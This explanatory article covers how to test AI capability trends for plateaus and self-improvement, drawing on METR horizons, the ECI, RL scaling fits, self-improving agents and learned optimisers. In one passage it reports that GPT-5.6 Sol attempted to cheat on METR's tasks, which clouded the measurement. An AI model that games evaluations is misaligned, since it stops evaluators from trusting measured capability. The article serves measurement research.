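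METR's time horizon has no theoretical upper limit, but the difficulty of METR's tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with version 1.1 of its tasks. As Lee explains, METR can find the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite.

An example shows how quickly the estimate deteriorates. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people 8 hours, there are ten of them, and the tester estimates a model's horizon from these ten alone. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the formula for the success rate gives:

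| Tasks solved out of ten | Estimated 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours |
| 7 | 21 hours |
| 8 | 40 hours |
| 9 | 101 hours |
| 10 | no upper limit |

One extra success adds 61 hours between the eighth task and the ninth. The longest tasks are also the least certain, because METR has fewer of them and more often has to estimate how long people would take. Nguyen and Fithian report that an expert set the time for 29 per cent of tasks in the whole suite because METR had no valid measurement.

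A saturated test can therefore produce a false acceleration as well as a false plateau. A chart that caps results at 16 hours will level off, while one that plots the central estimates may rise sharply. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could say whether the apparent speed-up of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. It is safest to mark results beyond the cap as "at least 16 hours" and leave them out of any fit that needs an exact value.

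To find out which kind of plateau has occurred, the tester can give the same models a harder test. If models that tied on the old test get clearly different scores on the new one, the old test was the limit. If they tie again, and the new test still has many tasks that none of them can do, the models have probably stopped improving at that kind of task. METR could not settle the matter this way for GPT-5.6 Sol because the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, as it reported in June 2026.

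### The record up to November 2026

The two-technology model of Ge and colleagues levels off after July 2026. By then, METR's original suite could no longer be used to test the model, but the ECI could, and it continued to rise. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra predicted.

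The index rose by about 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and by about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2. These end points show neither a plateau nor a dramatic acceleration since GPT-5, but two pairs of models are too few to rule out a modest change.

The evidence of acceleration is stronger for one company, Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

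Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two of METR's reservations. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine much of the case.

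Critics and supporters of the report disagreed about whether the data show a steeper trend or a single jump. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year and then rises by 29 in one year. The trend may have become steeper, or the index may have jumped 14 points on top of the old trend. Both descriptions give the same value at the end of that year, but in the following year the index would rise another 29 points if the trend is steeper and only 15 if there was a single jump.

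The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. The argument depends heavily on the few internal models, so it matters how they are dated. Dating public models by their release and internal ones by the end of their training is enough on its own to make the curve steepen at the end.

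METR also replaced the tests that had become too easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially on tasks that could be checked automatically, but the models were weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

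A single low score on a new kind of task doesn't establish a plateau, because it takes at least two measurements to tell whether the score is rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

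Those levels are far below what METR's chart would suggest for models with horizons of 12 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He adds that at an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. His evidence is a good reason not to read the minutes on METR's chart as minutes of ordinary office work, but it does not show a plateau, because the success rates were still rising steeply.

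### Plateaus within one training run

A plateau is easiest to study within a single training run, because the model, the data and the method stay the same while compute increases. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour).

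They held back 1,000 mathematics problems, tested the model on them every 100 training steps with 16 attempts per problem, and fitted this curve to the average pass rate R:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of 0.30 for R₀, 0.61 for A, 2,000 GPU-hours for C_mid and 1 for B, the formula gives:

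| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.455 | – |
| 4,000 | 0.507 | 0.052 |
| 8,000 | 0.548 | 0.041 |
| 16,000 | 0.576 | 0.028 |
| 32,000 | 0.592 | 0.016 |
| 64,000 | 0.601 | 0.009 |

The last doubling costs 16 times as much as the first and brings about a sixth of the gain.

Khatri and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extending the curve to 100,000. The actual results followed the extension closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also matched the results up to 45,000. These fits deserve more trust than a sigmoid fitted to 15 different AI models, because each run provides dozens of measurements of one system and a pass rate certainly has a ceiling. However, the test covers only a doubling or tripling of compute late in the run,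 when a flattening curve changes slowly.

The asymptote is a limit for one combination of model, data and training method. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by switching the final layer's calculations to 32-bit numbers. In their setup, one program generates the answers and another trains on them. The two had calculated slightly different probabilities for the same words, which distorted the training signal. Making the switch in both programs reduced the mismatch. Without this change, a tester would have seen a plateau at 0.52 and might have blamed the model or the data.

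Changing the loss function, the formula that training minimises, also raised the ceiling. Other choices that people had expected to matter, such as the order of the problems, mostly affected how fast the run approached its ceiling. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that longer answers and larger batches raise the ceiling but make early training less efficient. The performance curves of two recipes can therefore cross, and a tester who stops early may choose the recipe with the lower ceiling.

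Progress across many runs can continue even if every run levels off, as long as developers keep finding recipes with higher asymptotes. A good fit to one run gives no evidence of how long they will keep finding them.

### How to check for a plateau

1. Plot the measure against compute as well as time. A plateau requires that resources are still going in. Quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a developer's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the score rises by about 4 points a year. When the developer stops adding compute, the chart over time goes flat, although the system would respond to more compute just as before.
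2. Remove readings near the limit of the test, or mark them as lower bounds, before fitting any curve.
3. Hold back the latest points. In the first table of this section, an exponential fitted to years −4 to −1 overshoots the reading for year 0 by 38 per cent. When the fit includes year 0, the miss shrinks to 14 per cent and is much easier to overlook. The held-back period must be long enough for the curves to differ by more than the measurement error.
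4. Compare several curves, including one that continues steadily, one that speeds up and one with a ceiling. Fit them all by minimising the same kind of error, chosen in advance, and judge them on the held-back points. A curve with more adjustable values will usually fit the earlier points better, whether or not it predicts well.
5. State the ceiling that each curve implies, and the range of ceilings that fit about equally well. If the range has no upper end, the data do not show a plateau. If it is narrow, the next few models can test it, as Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tested the ceiling of about 200 minutes.

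## Testing AI systems that improve themselves

The ceiling of a training run depends on its recipe, and developers raise the ceiling by finding better recipes. A self-improving system does part of that search itself. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide such systems by which part changes. In some, the model's parameters change, for example because the model trains on material it wrote. In others, the model stays frozen and the agent rewrites its scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model).

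A system improves if its later versions perform better than earlier ones. Its growth compounds only if later versions are also better at making improvements, so that the same resources produce a larger gain in round 10 than in round 1. For example, a system that gains 5 points in every round improves steadily, but its growth does not compound.

### The test protocol

1. Keep some tasks out of the loop, and use different tasks to choose the best version and to give it a final score. Choosing the best of many versions creates an apparent gain. If ten versions would each solve half of all tasks, the best of them will score about 61 per cent on average in a test of 50 tasks. On fresh tasks it will fall back to about 50.
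2. Give every round the same budget, and count everything the loop spends, including failed attempts.
3. Run a control without the improvement step. The control gets the same model and budget, but carries nothing over from one attempt to the next. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of solving a task will solve it 76 per cent of the time in four independent attempts, without learning anything.
4. Repeat the whole run from several random starting points, or seeds, and report the spread.
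5. Continue well past the first peak. Fix the number of rounds in advance and report the last score as well as the best.
6. Check the scorer on answers that are known to be right. When Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, did this for a set of coding tasks, their scorer rejected the correct solution to 23 of the 50.

### Models that train on their own questions

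R-Zero is a method for training a language model on mathematics questions that it writes itself. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another copy, the Solver, answers each one several times. The Challenger's reward is

min(s, 1 − s) − a penalty for repetition

where s is the share of the Solver's answers that agree with the most common one. If nine answers out of ten agree, the first term is 0.1. If five agree, it is 0.5, the maximum, so the Challenger learns to write questions at the edge of the Solver's ability. The Solver then trains on the questions, with its own most common answer standing in for the correct one.

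Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, ran R-Zero for five rounds and compared it with their own modified version. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters:

| Method and model | Start | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4 billion | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse, 4 billion | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| R-Zero, 8 billion | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
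| R-Diverse, 8 billion | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

With R-Zero, the smaller model lost nearly all its gains. Li and colleagues attribute this to a "diversity illusion", in which the questions look varied but keep requiring the same skills. The illusion has two causes. R-Zero's penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the Challenger can return to question types from earlier rounds. The penalty also compares wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and wheels, even if the same equations solve both.

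R-Diverse keeps a memory of earlier questions and penalises the Challenger for asking similar ones. To compare two questions, it translates each into a short program that solves it and measures how similar the programs are. It also mixes old questions into the Solver's training. To test the method, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether new questions were equivalent to earlier ones. The share of repeats rose from 71 to 84 per cent under R-Zero and fell from 59 to 53 per cent under R-Diverse.

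The diagnosis is plausible. R-Diverse did not decline, even though it also trains the Solver on the most common answer, which nobody checks and which could harm the Solver when it is wrong. Removing the memory lowered the smaller model's score from 52.6 to 49.6, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it to 50.5. GPT-4o still judged more than half of R-Diverse's questions to be repeats, so the method reduces the problem without solving it. Coverage, one of Schaul's conditions for closed systems, is still poor.

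Five rounds are too few to show that R-Diverse keeps improving. A test that stopped after round three would have shown R-Zero improving too. R-Diverse's gains were also shrinking. The smaller model gained 2.7 points a round over the first three rounds and 1.0 a round over the next two, while the larger model's gains fell from 2.1 to 0.5. The main results give one value per round, with no range across repeated runs, so the last gains could be partly due to chance. Some scores also fell while the average rose. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, the larger model's score fell from 17.7 after round three to 12.2 after round five, below the 16.7 it had before any training.

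The choice of questions matters as much as the number of rounds. Li and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of R-Diverse's rounds and tested every version of the Solver on all of them. On each new set, the Solver from the round before scored 47.5, 50.5, 49.5, 48.0 and 47.0 per cent. These scores stayed flat because the Challenger targets questions that the Solver gets right about half the time. On the round-one set, however, the score rose from 47.5 per cent before training to 60.5 after round five.

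For growth to compound, a better Solver would have to lead the Challenger to write questions that improve a model more. A tester could check this by training a fresh copy of the original model on each round's questions, for the same number of steps, and comparing the gains on outside tests. If the questions from round five produced no larger gains than those from round one, growth would not be compounding.

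### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own program. It keeps an archive of its versions, picks one to produce a modified copy of itself, tests the copy and adds it to the archive. Because the best version stays in the archive, a run's best result can level off but not fall.

A self-improving agent is limited when a fixed, hand-written procedure tells it what to change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can edit this procedure too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the whole program, including itself. Both call the same language model, which stays frozen.

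The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents made similar progress over 80 iterations on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used for training and from 14 to 31 per cent on the full benchmark, most of which it had not seen. The hyperagents' score rose from 14 to 34 per cent on the training tasks and from 8 to 27 per cent on the full benchmark.

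Zhang and colleagues then tested hyperagents on two other jobs. One was to predict whether a conference accepted a paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. In training, the agents wrote rewards for walking, but the held-out task was to raise the robot's torso as high as possible, which favours jumping. Each method ran five times, for 100 iterations. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks, with 95 per cent intervals:

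| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 (0.59–0.75) | 0.37 (0.36–0.44) |
| Meta agent frozen | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) | 0.21 (0.18–0.35) |
| No archive | 0.00 (0.00–0.56) | 0.12 (0.00–0.35) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 (0.00–0.51) | 0.00 (0.00–0.09) |
| The same, adapted by hand | 0.59 (0.57–0.65) | 0.35 (0.31–0.39) |

The controls make this a much stronger test than a rising curve alone. Freezing the meta agent or discarding the archive removed most of the gain. However, the starting agent scored zero on papers because its answers were in the wrong format. If half the papers were accepted, guessing in the right format would score 0.50, so much of the rise to 0.71 may come from learning the format.

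Five runs is also a small sample. Zhang and colleagues report that hyperagents beat both controls and the original Darwin Gödel Machine at p < 0.05, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If the runs are the units of comparison, an exact test on five pairs can reach that level only if it is one-sided and hyperagents win every pair. Their advantage over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant.

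To measure whether an agent has become better at improving, Zhang and colleagues define

imp@k = test score of the best of k new task agents − test score of the starting task agent

The meta agent stays frozen while it produces the k task agents, so the measure captures its skill at that moment. They took hyperagents that had evolved on papers and robots and gave them a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, with k = 50:

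| Parts taken from the evolved hyperagent | imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) |
| Task agent only | 0.10 (0.00–0.56) |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 (0.55–0.66) |
| Both | 0.63 (0.54–0.63) |

This is good evidence that the evolved meta agents had learned something general about improving agents. Among other things, they had acquired a memory of past attempts and a tracker that compares the average of the last five scores with that of the previous five. The size of the gain is less certain, because the starting task agent again scored zero for answering in the wrong format.

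The evidence that these gains compound is weak. In a separate test, the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations. Runs that began with an evolved hyperagent reached 0.64 on the grading task, and runs that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier evolution seems to have given the runs a head start more than a higher final score. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and note that the tasks, the language model and the rules for selecting parents stayed fixed.

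A stronger test would save the meta agent at iterations 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and measure imp@50 for each with the same starting task agent, which should already answer in the right format. If imp@50 jumped once and then stayed flat, that would show that the system got better at improving only once. Compounding would require later meta agents to keep producing larger gains.

### Agents that keep notes and tools

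An agent can also learn from experience by writing things down. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested eight frozen models on chess, and some of them on small-board versions of Go and Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of the board. After each round of games, the model reviewed its training games and revised a store of notes, strategies and Python programs. It then began the next round with an empty context and the revised store.

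In the harder chess setting, each round had 16 training games, 12 held-out games at the same difficulty and 12 against stronger opponents. The model never saw the held-out games or their scores when it revised its store. Over 20 rounds, Claude Fable 5's held-out score rose from 37.5 per cent to an average of 73.3 over the last five tests. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 25.0 to 66.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from near zero to 36.9. Several other models' scores stayed close to their starting level, and a few fell. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent.

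With 12 games, a single result moves the score by 8 points, and the standard error is about 14 points for a player who wins half the games. The largest gains are too big to dismiss as noise, but small changes between rounds mean little. The study's counts also imply that each model had only one development run in each game setting, so the results do not show how much a second run would differ.

What the agents stored helps explain their gains. Claude Fable 5 wrote its own chess engine and fixed it after particular mistakes. For example, after throwing away winning positions, it changed how the engine handled repeated moves. But agents did not always use the helpful programs they had stored. GPT-5.6 Luna ignored its store in about 98 per cent of the chess decisions where something in it was relevant, while the strongest improvers ignored theirs in 2 to 6 per cent.

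Singh and colleagues define plasticity as the gain in held-out score per $1,000 spent on learning, including the cost of rejected revisions. An agent that gains 30 points for $200 has a plasticity of 150. If it then spends another $200 without improving, its plasticity falls to 75, so the result depends on when the tester stops. To avoid this, they fit the curve

score = S₀ + A × C^h / (C^h + C₅₀^h)

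where C is the cost so far, S₀ the starting score, A the total rise, C₅₀ the cost of half the rise and h the steepness. They measure plasticity up to the point where the curve has completed 90 per cent of its rise. On the board games together, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 298, Claude Opus 5 scored 233 and Claude Fable 5 scored 57, although Fable 5 reached the highest level of play. The unit is money, so a provider that halved its prices would double its model's plasticity.

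The ranking did not hold in NetHack, a long dungeon game, where GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds. Claude Opus 5.5 did not take part in the board games, but its average NetHack score rose from about 2,000 to 6,000. A curve fitted to its scores reached 90 per cent of its total rise by round 11.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the value of experience from the value of the extra computing used to write programs. The study lacks an important control, a model with the same budget but no feedback from its games, which might also have written a good chess engine. The fitted curve always levels off, at S₀ + A, so a good fit is no evidence of a ceiling. To look for compounding, a tester would compare the gain per $1,000 in successive stretches of the run, using opponents strong enough to leave room for improvement.

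### What a bounded score proves

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer a general argument that revising one's own work must bring diminishing returns. Suppose quality is a score between 0 and 1, and each round t raises its expected value by at least ηₜ, which is greater than zero. All the gains together cannot exceed the room left at the start:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − starting quality

When the maximum score is 1, an agent that starts at 0.4 can gain 0.1 at most six times. If the rounds go on forever, the gains must shrink towards zero.

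The proof is correct and needs no data, but it concerns only the score. The bounded version of the insatiable bandit showed that an agent can keep learning useful things while its reward barely moves. The theorem also applies to anything else with a bounded score, such as a student or a thermostat, so it can't be used to predict how soon an AI system will slow down.

The further claims about frozen models depend on two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the scaffold can let an agent reach new solutions without any change to the model. For instance, an agent that writes a program for testing its code might then complete repairs that it could not check before. The second is that each frozen model has a limit on quality that no scaffold it can build will exceed. On a score that stops at 1, this matters only if the limit is below 1. If both assumptions hold, a frozen model's performance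 must eventually level off, but its improvement could speed up before then. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors watch for changes to the scaffold as well as to the model.

Their own data are compatible with diminishing returns, but the cause is unclear. They gave two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 software faults. The stronger model's average gain was 0.156 in the second round, 0.068 in the third and 0.029 in the fourth, while the weaker model's was 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033. But the loop stopped as soon as a task passed, so the later rounds had fewer and harder tasks left to improve. Telling the agent which tests had failed made no detectable difference, but the experiment would have needed seven to nine times as many tasks for a reliable answer.

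In 401 sessions in which programmers worked with AI, the amount of code changed usually shrank from one saved version to the next. It shrank in a similar way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, so the pattern may come from how people edit code.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have designed, but not run, an experiment to test the assumption about scaffolds. The tester keeps the model fixed and adds abilities one at a time: running tests, searching code, and finally writing and keeping tools. At each level, the tester counts the tasks that the agent solves at least once in many attempts. If the count does not rise, these scaffolds do not extend what the agent can do.

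Hyperagents and the game-playing agents provide some evidence that they can, since both improved on held-out tasks while their models stayed frozen. Neither experiment can replace this one, though, because an agent that reaches a solution sooner can be mistaken for one that reaches new solutions.

### Societies of language-model agents

Self-improvement can also happen across a population, as when people improve on tools that others left behind. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world built to study this. Twenty agents, each run by the same frozen language model, start on a 50-by-50 grid. They need food, live for at most 100 steps and can reproduce. They can leave written artifacts on the grid, such as maps, warnings and rules for sharing food, which later agents can read and edit.

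The experiment had eight conditions, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps in each. In the basic condition (Core), food was scarce and writing used no energy. In other conditions, food was plentiful (Abundance), each artifact took energy to create (Artifact Cost), agents were told to be creative (Creative), or existing artifacts were invisible (Inert). Inert served as the control because agents could write but could not build on what others had written.

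A separate language model read the records afterwards, scored each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 against everything already written in that run, and traced which earlier artifacts had influenced it. Lineage depth is the length of the longest chain of influence. The complexity score combines how sophisticated the text's vocabulary is, how poorly the text compresses, how badly a language model predicts it, and how deeply its sentences nest.

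| Condition | Highly novel artifacts | Average complexity | Average length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.21% | 0.68 | 1,671 steps |
| Creative | 0.19% | 0.73 | 108 steps |
| Abundance | 1.06% | 0.63 | 419 steps |
| Artifact Cost | 0.98% | 0.60 | – |
| Inert | 0.12% | 0.60 | 2,251 steps |

In *TerraLingua*, the Abundance and Artifact Cost conditions produced about five times as large a share of highly novel artifacts as Core, but their artifacts were less complex. *TerraLingua* attributes the extra novelty to noisier writing that did not accumulate. The result supports measuring novelty and complexity separately, but this explanation for the extra novelty is less certain.

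The length of the record affects the novelty figures, because the first greeting in a run can score 5 and later ones much lower. If only the first ten artifacts in a run were highly novel, they would make up 1 per cent of the first 1,000 and 0.2 per cent of the first 5,000. Populations in Abundance died out sooner than those in Core, which may have raised Abundance's share of highly novel artifacts. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Creative had the shortest runs and a low share. Comparing the same number of artifacts from each run would remove the effect.

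Lineage depth also depends on how long a population lasts. The deepest lineage averaged 175 links in Core and 102 in Abundance, but Core's populations lasted four times as long. Per 100 steps, that is roughly 10 links in Core and 24 in Abundance. The comparison with Inert is more convincing, because its populations lasted longest and still had shallow lineages. It shows that being able to read earlier artifacts led agents to build on them.

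The complexity score does not distinguish structure from noise, since random text also compresses poorly and is hard to predict. The published comparison also averages each run over its whole length, so it does not show whether complexity rose during a run.

Even a long lineage of complex texts may not make agents more capable. Growth compounds only if the texts help later agents survive or write more useful texts. A tester could give new populations of agents the texts that existed at step 100, 500 or 1,000 of an earlier run, and compare how the populations fare under the same conditions. A control group would receive the same amount of text with its contents shuffled.

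### The loop through the laboratories

Companies that use AI to develop AI are part of the largest self-improving system. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models directed 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic did not find a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

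The two findings are compatible. If all work counts equally and people do as much as before, an AI share of 26 per cent makes the total about 1.35 times what people do alone (1/0.74). The share would have to reach 50 per cent to double the total. AI also helps with work that people lead, which would add to the total, while routine tasks may account for a smaller share of progress than of work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index needs to be checked by people who do not know which work the AI led. The raters should also stay the same from month to month.

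*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even if the number of researchers, computing power and all other outside inputs stay fixed. A high share of AI-led work would not prove that this is happening. The paper's model uses elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent.

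Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Let Ȧ be the rate at which A rises, and C the capability of the models. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on the rate of new ones. It is below 1 if discoveries become harder to find. The second term is the feedback loop through AI, in which better algorithms make more capable models that then help find better algorithms.

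Suppose the first term is 0.5. If a 1 per cent rise in A raises C by 0.4 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in C raises Ȧ by 0.8 per cent, the loop adds 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the total is 0.82. The percentage growth rate of A then falls by about 12 per cent each time A doubles. If a 1 per cent rise in C raised Ȧ by 1.5 per cent instead, the total would be 1.1, and the growth rate would rise by about 7 per cent with each doubling. If the total were exactly 1, A would grow exponentially.

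Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents launched. At that rate, productivity doubles with every eight points on the index, compared with every five at the 15 per cent threshold.

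The comparison uses the same index on both sides, which avoids part of the problem with the index's units. If Epoch AI divided each point into two, the estimate and the threshold would both roughly halve. Data quality is a harder problem, since engineers' reported gains may not match the effect on research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough. They also note that the return has been increasing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

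The loop could also weaken as it speeds up. AI may do most of the work in a research project while people still choose the questions, or researchers may have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Capabilities could also grow quickly on the narrow tasks used to optimise algorithms without growing as much on economically valuable work.

The steeper trend that METR examined at Anthropic does not settle the question, because inputs such as computing power changed over the same period. For stronger evidence, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among staff, data and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With such figures for several generations of models, outsiders could estimate the size of each effect and see whether their combined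 strength was approaching 1.

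## Where the tests fail for learned optimisers

Most tests of open-endedness assume that the optimisation rule stays fixed, as it does in evolution and ordinary training. A learned optimiser gets its rule from training, and the rule may change during the test. This breaks several of the tests' assumptions. Some of the resulting errors hide real growth, and others make a system seem to grow when it does not.

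### Networks have no obvious parts to count

Evolutionary activity statistics, with their counters and neutral shadow, work for genes because organisms copy them and selection removes some of them. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, adjusts all the parameters slightly at every step without copying or removing any.

If a tester treats each parameter as a component, every counter reads 10,000 after 10,000 steps, because all the parameters exist throughout training. A control run with random updates gives identical counters, so subtracting them leaves nothing, and the tester has to conclude that the network shows no adaptive activity. If the tester instead treats each exact parameter value as a component, nearly every component disappears after one step. With either choice, the test can't distinguish a network that learns to play Go from one that learns nothing.

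An experiment by Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), described in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, comes closer to what the statistics require. They trained a population of ten learned optimisers. About every three hours, they compared two randomly chosen members on 100 tasks and kept the parameters of the better one. A tester could build a shadow by keeping a random member of each pair, but this would remove only the effect of selection, since the members would still learn between comparisons. With ten members, diversity also can't exceed ten.

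Counting skills is more practical. The tester saves the system at regular intervals, runs every saved version on the same large set of tasks, and gives each task a counter that rises when a version passes. Frozen copies of a few versions, tested equally often, can serve as the control, because any skill that seems to appear in a frozen copy is due to luck.

Suppose a frozen copy of the system passes each of 100 tasks 5 per cent of the time. Over 20 runs of the whole set, it will pass about 64 of the tasks at least once, which looks like 64 new skills. If a skill counts only after three passes in a row, the expected number of false skills falls below one. This method still misses any skill that no task in the set requires.

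### Progress that stops outside the training tasks

A trained update rule can keep improving on tasks like those in its training without improving on any others. The best-documented case is VeLO (Versatile Learned Optimizer). Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained it on a wide variety of mostly small tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for a month.

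The team then compared VeLO with Adam, a standard hand-written update rule, on 83 tasks similar to the training tasks. VeLO trained faster on every one, even though the team had tuned Adam's step size for each task. On about half the tasks, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss.

The team also documented where VeLO stopped working well:

| What changed | What happened |
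|---|---|
| Size of the network | VeLO fell behind hand-written rules above about 500 million parameters and was unstable on a language model with 8 billion |
| Length of the run | Its relative performance worsened as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps |
| Starting point | The loss jumped when VeLO took over a network that another optimiser had partly trained |
| Kind of task | In one experiment with a simulated four-legged robot, the robot learned only to stand still |

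These limits match VeLO's training. Its practice runs had at most 200,000 steps and always began with random parameters. Few of the practice networks had even 25 million parameters, and none of the tasks involved reinforcement learning.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues independently compared VeLO with five hand-written optimisers at their default settings, using four tasks from a public benchmark. VeLO had the lowest training loss on one of the four tasks. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, its training loss was more than twice Adam's, although its loss on unseen photographs was the lowest of the six optimisers. It did not train faster overall. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the 83 original test tasks may have been too similar to the ones VeLO trained on.

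Later learned optimisers take far less compute to train and work on a wider range of tasks. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) reported in *Celo* that their optimiser, after 24 GPU-hours of training, beat VeLO and 15 hand-written rules on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. But Celo did not work on large tasks, which Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, attribute to its learned schedule of step sizes.

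In Celo2, the user sets the step size and a fixed formula rescales each update. Celo2 was trained for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with images of 8 by 8 pixels, and could then train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters without becoming unstable. In *μLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) adapted learned optimisers to networks of different widths. Their optimisers also transferred better to networks five times as deep and runs 25 times as long as those used in training.

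*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) addresses the length of runs. Earlier methods start every practice run from scratch, so the optimiser practises early steps a lot and late ones little. The paper's method, ELO, saves each practice run at its lowest loss, before progress stalled or reversed, and often resumes from there.

Celo2 trained with ELO beat two well-tuned hand-written rules, AdamW and Muon, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon had the lowest loss. Learned optimisers therefore work over a wider range of model sizes than in VeLO's time, but their advantage over the best hand-written rule still disappears at larger sizes.

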